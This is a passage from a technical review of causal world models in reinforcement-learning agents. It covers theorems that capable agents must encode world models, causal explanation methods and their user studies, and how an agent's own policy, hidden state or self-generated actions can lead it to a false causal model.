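In the workshop version, however, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. They also require an optimal policy, whereas Theorem 2 allows some regret. Their method therefore recovers the rest of the environment but not the agent's immediate effects, which are a large part of what an agent needs a causal model for. In tasks that unfold over time, the observer has to know only the effects within a single time step and can recover the effects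 on the next step.

Mechanisms that change over time are another difficulty. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation raises soil moisture in the dry season but not in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. A model extracted from two consecutive rainy days would have no arrow from irrigation to moisture.

### Many goals in one environment

An agent can also be versatile by pursuing many different goals in an unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for this case. Its world model is a table of transition probabilities, where each entry p is the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The paper assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

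A goal in their setting is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If this holds for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then an observer can recover each transition probability p from the agent's policy with an error of at most

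$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The agent has to push it 100 times, and its first action commits it to betting on either at most k openings or more than k. A competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 69 or less and on "at most k" when k is 70 or more, so the observer can infer from the switching point that the probability is about 0.7.

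Goal depth affects this bound more than the failure rate does. For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 51 has an error of at most 0.105. Removing all its failures lowers this limit only to 0.1, while raising the depth to 501 instead lowers it to 0.033. The bound is weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound for the same agent at depth 51 allows an error of nearly 0.007, almost seven times the probability. A capable agent's world model may therefore cover common transitions but leave out rare ones.

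Agents whose goals concern only the next step need no world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent's policy is perfect, we can't use it to derive useful limits on any transition probability. To choose between two actions, the agent only needs to know which is more likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

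Richens and colleagues ran experiments in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained always failed at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them, but the models recovered from these agents were fairly accurate on average. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agents kept their average failure rate to 4% or less.

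This theorem requires less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's. Suppose the valve and the tank are both part of the state, and the valve affects the tank within one time step. A table that gives the probability of each combination of valve and tank after each action is enough to plan for any goal. But almost any such table is compatible with either the valve affecting the tank or the tank affecting the valve. If someone jams the valve open, the table does not show whether the tank will respond, so an agent that could achieve every goal in the original environment may not know what to do. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

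### Chance, hidden states and memory

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still has to learn about its environment. The paper also shows that the agent has to master far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

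In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaced the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of bets. This requirement is more realistic, but it adds a term to the error bound that is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink with longer goals.

Nayebi also worked out that if the agent's choice of an action counts as an intervention, the recovered table gives the effects of actions but does not answer counterfactual questions. For example, two actions might each succeed half the time. The table does not show whether they would succeed on the same occasions or on opposite ones, so we can't tell from it whether an agent that failed with one action would have succeeded with the other.

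Recovery becomes harder when the agent can't see the full state. Different hidden mechanisms can then produce the same observable behaviour for every goal up to a given depth, so low regret does not determine which mechanism is at work. Cifuentes extends the recovery theorem to partly hidden environments, but Nayebi notes that the goals in that work are still fully observable. Without that condition, Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must remember enough to tell two histories apart if they call for clearly different predictions about what will follow. For example, a robot in one of two identical corridors, only one of which leads to a lift, must keep track of which corridor it entered. This applies only to differences that the agent's tasks test, so a robot that never needs the lift can forget which corridor it is in.

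### Is the model inside the agent?

Apart from Nayebi's result about memory, these theorems are about what an observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. In principle, a policy could be a huge table listing an action for every goal and history. An observer could calculate the transition probabilities from this table, even though the agent would never calculate or use them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. No real agent could store such a table for a complicated environment, which makes a compact internal model more plausible, but the theorem does not prove that the agent has one.

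Nayebi's result bears more directly on the agent's internal workings, because it requires different internal states for different histories. Stronger evidence comes from examining and changing those states. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

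A model recovered from behaviour may also differ from the one the agent uses. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the true environment, so its algorithm recovers the true transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that if an observer instead assumed that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm would return that model, including its mistakes.

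An agent that acts on a badly wrong causal model must have high regret under at least one of the shifts that Richens and Everitt consider, but that shift may never have occurred in training. Richens and Everitt say that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, yet no agent can learn a model that its training data do not determine. The theorems establish what a fully robust agent must know, but they don't show that any particular trained agent has learned it.

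## Does a causal model make an agent easier to understand?

An observer could recover a causal model from a robust agent's behaviour with enough carefully chosen tests, but this is too slow for someone who wants to know why an agent has just done something. Researchers usually build a separate causal model with named variables and turn parts of it into sentences or diagrams. These explanations can help people predict what the agent will do, but they can be false even when they are clear and convincing.

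### From a causal graph to an answer

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explained an agent's actions in a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and train units to destroy an opponent. The agent is model-free, meaning it learns which actions bring reward without learning to predict their effects, so Madumal and colleagues had to supply a causal model themselves.

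An action influence model is a causal graph in which each arrow belongs to an action. For example, the arrow from workers to supply depots applies only when the agent builds a depot. People draw the graph by hand, and a regression program fits the equations to the agent's experience during training. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that influences it, so when the agent builds a depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

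To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward. The chain runs from supply depots to the agent's own units, then to destroyed enemy units and buildings. Long chains would overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the beginning, the end and whatever comes just before the end, which in this case is the whole chain.

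To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the agent's actual situation with one in which barracks would have been the better choice. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units. The program uses the learned equations to work out the alternative, which in this example differs only in having three supply depots. It discards everything the two situations share and uses the remaining difference, one depot against three, to fill in a template. The resulting answer says that building a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings. It omits the two numbers, so it leaves out the most useful information, which is that, according to the model, the agent would have built barracks if it had already had three depots.

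Madumal and colleagues also checked whether the model could predict the agent's next action, since a model that can't is unlikely to help a person predict it. The model was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method doesn't handle well.

### What people gained from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing. Three groups could also ask "why" and "why not" questions and received different kinds of answers. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one.

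| What participants received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Names of variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the people without causal explanations had learned very little about the agent. People given the standard causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given only the video (p = 0.006) and those given the lists of variables (p = 0.034). People given the more detailed version did not score significantly higher than either of those groups.

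Participants also found the causal explanations more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the lists of variables. Compared with the video alone, the causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. None of the measures of trust improved significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, a good explanation should not have raised trust.

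The amount of explanation also affects trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of a trustworthy system whose decisions follow from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People trusted the system more when an explanation contrasted the chosen action with an alternative than when they received the full explanation. They trusted it less with a full explanation than with none, perhaps because the full explanations were too long or complicated.

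### Learning the model instead of drawing it

Drawing a graph by hand requires an expert who already knows how the environment works. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, instead learn the graph from records of the agent's actions and their results. They use a statistical test to check whether each variable at the current time step still helps predict each variable at the next when the action and all the other current variables are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one.

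A neural network then learns how each variable depends on its direct causes. It weights each cause according to the action, so the program can ignore causes that hardly matter for that action. To explain a decision, the program simulates the next few steps, copies the graph once for each step and keeps only the paths that lead from the current state to the reward.

In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for every marine it trains in StarCraft II. To explain why the agent builds supply depots, the program traces a chain over four steps. The depots increase from 7 to 11, which allows the barracks to increase from 1 to 6, and the barracks then produce six marines. A shorter version of the explanation includes only the depots, the marines and the reward.

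Yu and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with a known causal model and many spurious correlations. It classified 99.3% of the possible dependencies correctly. When they skipped the statistical tests and relied on the network's weights alone, accuracy fell to 90.0%. They did not test whether the explanations helped people.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) describes COMET, a program meant to produce a model that a person can read as a list of rules. COMET finds the objects on the screen of an Atari game and searches for short equations that connect their positions to values in the game's memory. It then searches for equations that describe how those values change. In Pong, for instance, it might find that the ball's height equals a certain memory value minus 14, and that a second value is added to the first at every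 step. A language model then labels the second value as the ball's vertical speed.

COMET used about 8,000 steps of human play per game to identify the memory values that determine the objects' positions in Pong and in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. It needs access to the game's memory, and real environments have nothing equivalent. Dillies and colleagues argue that this restricts the method less than it seems, because most agents do at least some of their training in simulators. They have not yet tested the rules on users either.

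### Later tests with people

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) did test learned graphs on people, but only on eight experienced strategy-game players. Experts chose the variables, such as the number of each type of unit, and a program estimated how each variable affected the others. The players predicted what an agent would do in a simple strategy game. With a causal graph of the current situation, they answered correctly in all eight cases. With importance scores for each variable and access to earlier moments in the game, they were right in four of eight. Their average trust ratings were between 4 and 4.75 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory because it was too small for a statistical comparison.

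The graphs were not always easy to read. One player saw that two types of unit each had a negative effect on the other and thought this was a contradiction. With the experimenter's help, the player understood it as a trade-off, since resources spent on one type are not available for the other.

People can also benefit from a model that has no readable graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. About half of them also saw pictures of what the surroundings should have looked like for the robot to act correctly. A world model trained alongside the agent generated these pictures. Participants who saw them identified the cause of failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They also reported more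 satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. But the comparison group received no explanation, so the study does not show whether a causal graph would have helped more or less than the pictures.

People's ratings of their own understanding can be misleading. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the game Ms. Pac-Man. They tested four explanation methods, none of which used a causal graph. Participants were right 53% of the time when they saw clips of the agent in similar situations, and 29% of the time when they read a description of its next action. Guessing would give 25%. Yet they rated their understanding almost equally with the two methods, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5.

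The prediction scores in the studies of causal graphs are therefore better evidence than the satisfaction ratings, but they also have limits. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who can predict its next action may still not know what it is trying to achieve.

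### When a clear explanation is false

A causal explanation can be right about the environment but wrong about the agent, because the agent's policy may depend on something other than the causal model. It can also report the agent's causal model accurately when that model is wrong about the environment.

In Pong, an explanation of an agent's behavior can fail to match its policy. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Dillies and colleagues describe an agent that reached the maximum score. A map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent suggested that it understood how to return the ball past the opponent, but when they hid the opponent, the agent moved the wrong way and missed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also reports that an agent used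 the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, but warns that a drop in performance after such a change may only mean that an agent adapts badly.

This agent was following the other paddle, but someone using a perfect model of Pong might explain that it moved up because the ball was rising and a paddle must meet the ball to return it. That explanation would be true of the game but wrong about why the agent moved. Any causal model built separately from the policy can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs summarise the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

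Yu and colleagues reduce the gap between the agent and its explanation by using the same causal model to train the agent and to explain it. In their experiments, the agent performed nearly as well as agents trained with denser models. But the policy is still a separate neural network. Even in a perfect simulation of Pong, the opponent's paddle would stay level with the ball, so an agent trained there could learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball.

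Another approach is to disturb the agent. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) make random changes to a policy's actions and record the effect on the total reward. They then train a simplified causal model to respond to such changes in roughly the same way as the full system. The explanation is therefore based on what the policy actually does, including its biases and failures. To find out which inputs the policy relies on, researchers would have to change the inputs instead, for example by hiding the paddle.

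Other systems can also identify a cause without acting on it. *EMBER-Bench* (2026) tested 16 AI models on decisions that depended on earlier events in a video. The models chose the right action 33.6% of the time when they could identify its cause and 34.2% of the time when they could not. However, the question about the cause mentioned the action, so a model may have answered it by matching the action to a clip.

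The opposite failure, a faithful report of a false model, appeared when Yu and colleagues left out the statistical tests and let every variable influence every other. In the marine-training task, the agent tended to own more supply depots as the game went on, so the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting how many depots there would be after the agent built some. In words, this part of the model means that if the agent builds supply depots, their number will rise to 4 because the game time is 140. That sentence reports the model correctly, but time doesn't produce depots. If the agent had built none before then, it would end up with fewer than the model predicts.

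A fluent explanation like this is most likely to mislead someone who can't check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who judged a language model's answers to problems. When people thought they might be able to solve a problem given more time, a short summary of the model's reasoning led them to accept more wrong answers than any other kind of explanation did. Presenting arguments both for and against the answer reduced this risk.

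A readable graph gives people a chance to catch the mistake. Anyone who knows the game can see that an arrow from time to depots makes no sense, whereas in an ordinary neural network the same error would be spread over thousands of numbers. COMET made a similar mistake in Pong. It learned the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's speed, because this is simpler than the true rule and almost always gives the same result. Since the rule is written out, a reader can test it by changing the ball's speed. Dillies and colleagues plan to have COMET make such interventions itself.

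Even when an agent has a causal model, someone still has to inspect its graph. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that a causal model had made an agent's choices 36 times safer. The model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the task had tested only whether the model could extrapolate to new action values.

Readers also notice arrows that contradict what they know more easily than arrows that only sound plausible. When Zhang and colleagues required stronger evidence for each arrow, one of the first to disappear led from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units, although barracks do produce heavy units in that game. When they required still stronger evidence, the graph lost both arrows between heavy and ranged units, which the puzzled player had learned to see as a sensible trade-off.

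Missing arrows can also be informative. The graph that Yu and colleagues learned for the marine-training task has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent had not built extra workers often enough for the effect to show up in the data.

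## How can an agent's own behaviour teach it a false causal model?

An agent's policy determines which situations end up in its data, so a habit can hide true arrows from a causal graph, as in the marine-training task, or add false ones. Volodin and colleagues studied this in a small grid world, where a program that learned from the agent's experience wrongly inferred that keys improve health.

### Keys, food and health

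The agent in this world loses health at every step, and the episode ends when its health runs out. Eating food restores health. Opening a chest uses up a key and brings a reward. A button turns a lamp on and off but doesn't affect reward. The correct graph therefore has an arrow from food to health and none from keys to health.

In the simplest version, the items lie in random places on a five-by-five grid. The second version has a fixed map, and the agent must collect the key before the food. The third has a ten-by-ten grid with the food close to the key and the chest far away. In the second and third versions, the agent usually holds a key when it eats. Volodin and colleagues collected data from random behaviour and from a policy trained for reward. Both kinds of data led to the correct graph in the simplest version, but hardly ever in the other two.

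The program first turns each observation into a list of variables, such as health and the number of keys, by a rule that Volodin and colleagues wrote by hand. It then predicts every variable at the next step as a weighted sum of all the variables at the current step:

$$f_{t+1} = W f_t + b$$

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared prediction errors but also penalises large weights, which pushes weights that contribute little towards zero. The program then draws an arrow wherever a large weight remains. A weighted sum can't express a condition such as "food and a key at the same time", so Volodin and colleagues added such combinations as extra variables.

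This is a version of Granger causality, which counts one variable as a cause of another if its past values help predict the other's future values. The method never treats a later event as the cause of an earlier one, but it can mistake a predictor for a cause. For example, a rooster's crowing comes before sunrise and helps predict it without causing it. Similarly, holding a key comes before a rise in health because of the order in which the agent visits things.

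Food is still the real cause of health, but the combined variable "food and a key" can predict health better than food alone in the agent's data. This is because Volodin and colleagues made the food signal unreliable, so that it sometimes shows food on empty cells. The combined variable excludes every false sighting that occurs when the agent has no key, and it misses few real meals because the agent nearly always has a key by the time it eats. Opening a chest, which uses up the key, and then eating would expose the error.

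### When random behaviour is enough

Volodin and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses its actions at random will produce data that single out the correct causal graph, given unlimited data and a program that always finds the best fit. The proof applies to the case that learning theorists call realizable, where one graph predicts every variable without error under all policies and every other graph makes errors under at least one policy.

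The proof treats random behaviour as a random choice among fixed plans of action, each with some chance of being chosen. A graph's average error under random behaviour is therefore a weighted average of its errors under all the plans. Squared errors can't be negative, so the average is zero only if the error is zero under every plan.

Even in this case, the lottery can take a very long time to draw the plan that matters. A plan made up of 20 particular choices between two actions comes up about once in a million attempts. The proof also fails when no graph fits perfectly. Finding the best-fitting graph then means trading off errors in some situations against errors in others, and the policy determines how much each situation counts.

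### Hidden state

One reason the fit can be imperfect is that the program can't observe everything. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction with probability p. The left corridor leads to a lift and the right one to stairs, but the corridors look identical, and the program predicts each step only from the one before it. Once the robot is in either corridor, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a lift with probability p and stairs with probability 1 − p.

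A robot that turns left nine times in ten will therefore learn a model in which this kind of corridor leads to a lift 90% of the time. A robot that usually turns right will learn a model in which it seldom does. The first model has an average squared error of 2p(1 − p), or 0.18 with p = 0.9, however much data the robot collects. If the robot then starts always turning right, the error rises to 1.62. The robot would avoid this problem if it remembered which way it had turned.

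Information that the policy uses but the model lacks can have a similar effect. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear brings a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly brings −0.5, and running away brings 0. The agent sees which bear it has met, but its model predicts reward from the planned actions alone.

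If the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, the model will predict a reward close to 1 for going to the forest and hugging. An agent that committed to a hug in advance would get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. Suppose staying at home brings 0.6. Even an agent that always treats each bear correctly gets only 0.5 from the forest, so it should stay at home, but an agent that acts on the model's prediction will go out. Rezende and colleagues correct this by adding a variable to the model through which the agent's information affects its choice of action.

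### Noise and rarely visited states

The other reason for an imperfect fit is noise, which does most damage when the informative situations are rare. Volodin and colleagues analysed an environment in which two places, here called the near door and the far door, each bring a reward of 1. At the start, one action leads straight to the near door. To reach the far door, the agent must choose the other action n + 1 times in a row, and a wrong choice on the way sends it back to the start.

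The program receives only two signals. The first comes on at both doors but fails with probability p. It represents an unreliable sensor's reading of the true cause of the reward, which is being at a rewarding door. The second, spurious signal comes on only at the near door and never fails there.

If the agent acts at random, each attempt from the start has a probability of 1/2 of ending at the near door and 1/2<sup>n+1</sup> of ending at the far door. Otherwise the agent returns to the start and tries again. The probability that an episode ends at the far door is therefore

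$$q = \frac{1/2^{n+1}}{1/2 + 1/2^{n+1}} = \frac{1}{2^n + 1}$$

A program that predicts a reward whenever the first signal is on has a mean squared error of p, because it is wrong only when the sensor fails. A program that uses the second signal is wrong only at the far door, so its error is q. The true cause gives the lower error if p is smaller than q. The table gives the results for p = 0.1 and the weights on the two signals when a program can use both.

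| n | Error using the true cause | Error using the spurious signal | Weights when using both (true, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.83, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.38, 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.01, 0.99 |

Lengthening the path by one step, from n = 3 to n = 4, makes the spurious signal the better single predictor. When the program can use both signals, the change is gradual. The true cause has a weight of q/(p + q − pq), which shrinks as the far door becomes harder to reach. At n = 3 or n = 4 the program might draw both arrows, but at n = 10 it would draw only the false one.

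More episodes of the same random behaviour would not help, because the agent would still visit the far door in the same small share of them. A perfect sensor would help a great deal, because if p is zero, the true cause fits every episode and one visit to the far door is enough to rule out the spurious signal.

### Skilled agents and narrow data

Random behaviour reaches every situation occasionally, but training for reward can make the data narrower because the agent settles on a few routes. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the result policy confounding. The policy influences both the agent's current and later observations, so it can create a correlation between them.

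In one maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals the agent should visit. The correct goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of -1. A trained agent takes a different route after each signal. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Under this policy, reaching the green goal always brings a reward. But if someone placed the agent there, the reward would depend on the forgotten signal.

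Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that pushed the agent from one route onto the other. They used PPO, a common training method that learns only from the current policy's data. Performance on the icy maze improved at first, then fell once the agent had settled on its routes. DQN, a method that also learns from stored experience, handled the ice well when it kept the last 100,000 steps but not when it kept only 10,000, because the smaller store soon contained little except the latest routes. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones also prevented the problem in this maze, but was not enough in a task where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

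How an agent learns from its data also matters. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studied the advantage, which measures how much better an action turns out than the average across situations the agent treats as the same. Using the advantage instead of the raw return makes updates smaller for routine cases and larger for rare ones. In three simple environments, agents trained with the advantage coped with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on raw returns did not. Using the advantage does not fully solve the problem, since PPO normally uses it too. Suau found that details such as the number of samples in each update can significantly affect what the agent learns.

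### Surviving every policy

If the best-fitting graph depends on the policy, some other standard has to decide which graph is right. Volodin and colleagues choose the graph whose error is smallest under the policy that is worst for it:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G)$$

L<sub>π</sub>(G) is the average squared error of graph G on data from policy π. In the example with two doors, the spurious signal has an error of 1 under a policy that always heads for the far door, while the true cause never has an error above 0.1. The definition therefore favours the true cause, no matter how rarely a random agent would reach the far door. In practice no one can try every policy, so Volodin and colleagues try a limited number and reward the agent for finding policies that expose errors.

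This definition covers only what the agent can bring about by its own actions, whereas the minimax guarantee for causal predictors covers interventions of any strength. A graph can therefore hold under every policy without being causal. In the example, the first signal is only a sensor reading, and switching it on by hand would not produce a reward. But no policy in that environment can tamper with the sensor, so the arrow from the signal to the reward stays in the graph.

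In the example with two corridors, the definition selects a model that assigns probability 1/2 each to the lift and the stairs. This model is safe because its error is 0.5 under every policy, but it does not describe the mechanism, in which the robot's turn determines where it ends up.

Judging models by their worst-case error can also allow false arrows. With p = 0.1, a model that gives the true cause a weight of 1 can give the spurious signal any weight up to 0.2 without raising its worst-case error. A preference for fewer arrows would remove this false arrow. The problem is harder if some policy leads to a screen of random static, where every model has an error of 2. The worst-case error is then 2 whether a model uses the right signal or the wrong one, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

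Rezende and colleagues call a model causally correct "with respect to a set of interventions" if it stays accurate after any of them. In these terms, the minimax definition aims for a model that is correct under the changes an agent can make itself. That may be enough for planning in a stable environment, but it gives no protection if a technician rewires the sensor, because the agent could not have learned the effect of the rewiring by following any policy.

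### An agent's own actions as evidence

A model can also go wrong after training, through wrong inferences from what the agent has just done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it, as language models do. A sequence model trained on records of an expert's actions can act as an agent by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next.

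Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the records include the choice and the result but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records gives each box a probability of 1/2, because it has no information about which is right. If it then picks box 1 at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in the records whoever opened box 1 found a prize there, but the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

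The expert's knowledge is a confounder, since it determined both the choice and the result. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The belief about θ should depend on who chose the action:

$$\text{expert's action:}\quad P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\text{own action:}\quad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

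The factor P(a | θ) represents what the expert's choice reveals about θ. An agent that chose its action without knowing θ has to leave this factor out and learn only from the action's result.

Ortega and colleagues also tried a task with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as its own action, an intervention, the probability that lever 3 is the best falls from 20% to 8%. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert's supposed choice outweighs the bad result, and each further failure doubles the odds of lever 3 against any other lever. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model settled on a wrong lever twice when it treated its pulls as the expert's, but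 came to favour the best lever every time when it treated them as interventions.

Imitators that repeat their own last action in this way are said to latch. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback in a similar task (*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, 2022). A slight change in either could determine whether imitators that treated their own past actions as the expert's matched the expert after 2,000 steps. A less reliable expert made latching less common, because an action then carries less information about the hidden fact. Imitators that treated past actions as their own matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

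A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already generated. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs a guess, "Maxwell". Most people who name an author know who it is, so the model may then continue as if its guess were reliable information.

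A larger model or more records of the same kind will not remove this error, because the prediction is correct for the experts in the records. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert reveals what they would have done at each step. Douglas and colleagues managed without an expert by training a model further on its own attempts, marked with their real outcomes. To open a lock in their game, the model had to set 15 switches to a secret code, but only the experts in its training data knew the correct settings for five of them. The further training barely raised how often the model opened the lock, from 16.3% to 17.1% of the time, but it cut a measure of the gap between predicted and actual success from 1.39 to 0.18. The real outcomes are essential, because Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text without any such check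 will only confirm its delusions.

A related effect occurs even when no relevant information is hidden from the agent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a table of numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. When they inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, its later additions became less accurate, and this happened with larger models too. This may be because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and further errors are a plausible continuation of text that already contains errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when all their previous answers were wrong.

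Sometimes an agent's own action is evidence about something it can't see. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that interact with others built like themselves, such as copies of the same AI model. If two identical copies face the same choice, each can predict the other's decision from its own, because the same program produces both. An agent that treated its choice as an intervention with no link to its copy's choice would predict the copy badly. In the example with two boxes, by contrast, nothing connects the model's random pick to the location of the prize. An agent therefore needs to know what causes its actions before it can tell which of them are evidence.

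## When do the data fail to reveal the right structure?

An agent's habits can keep it from collecting evidence against a false causal model. But even data from every situation are often compatible with several causal graphs. Causal discovery, or inferring a causal graph from data, therefore relies on assumptions. When one of them fails, the inferred graph can contain arrows for effects that don't exist or arrows that point the wrong way.

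### Independence tests and scores

Suppose again that rain wets the pavement and wet pavements make people fall. Most causal discovery programs analyze such data in one of two ways.

One kind of program tests whether variables are independent. The best-known example, the PC algorithm, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases in which certain other variables have the same values. For example, rain and falls are independent among days with equally wet pavements, so the algorithm removes the line between them and keeps the lines that connect each of them to wet pavement.

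To find the directions, it looks for colliders. If rain and falls both caused the wet pavement, they could be independent overall but would become dependent among days with equally wet pavements. Here they are dependent overall and independent among such days, so the pavement is not a collider. Three graphs remain: the true chain from rain to falls, the reversed chain, and a fork in which the wet pavement causes both rain and falls.

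The other kind of program gives each graph a score for how well it fits the data, subtracts a penalty for every arrow, and searches for the highest total. There are 25 possible graphs without loops for three variables and about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> for ten, so most such programs improve a graph step by step instead of trying them all. Scoring doesn't settle the directions here either. The three graphs have two arrows each, and they fit equally well because the same joint probability factorises in three ways:

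$$P(r)\,P(w \mid r)\,P(f \mid w) = P(w)\,P(r \mid w)\,P(f \mid w) = P(f)\,P(w \mid f)\,P(r \mid w)$$

Graphs that imply exactly the same independencies are called Markov equivalent and form an equivalence class. Tench and Demeester (2026) note in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* that, even under ideal conditions, observational data generally identify only the equivalence class of the true graph. This class can be large; for example, a chain of 50 variables without colliders has 50 graphs in its class.

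### What observation leaves open

Even narrowing the graphs to an equivalence class requires two assumptions. Causal sufficiency means that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph.

Without assumptions, observational data reveal much less. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits Bareinboim and colleagues with proving that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. In other words, as *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains, there is always a second model that predicts the same observations but different effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as a way of stating that correlation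 never implies causation without assumptions.

Sales data alone can't show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, according to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). If the shop has always raised prices in its busiest weeks, its records may even suggest that customers buy more when prices are high.

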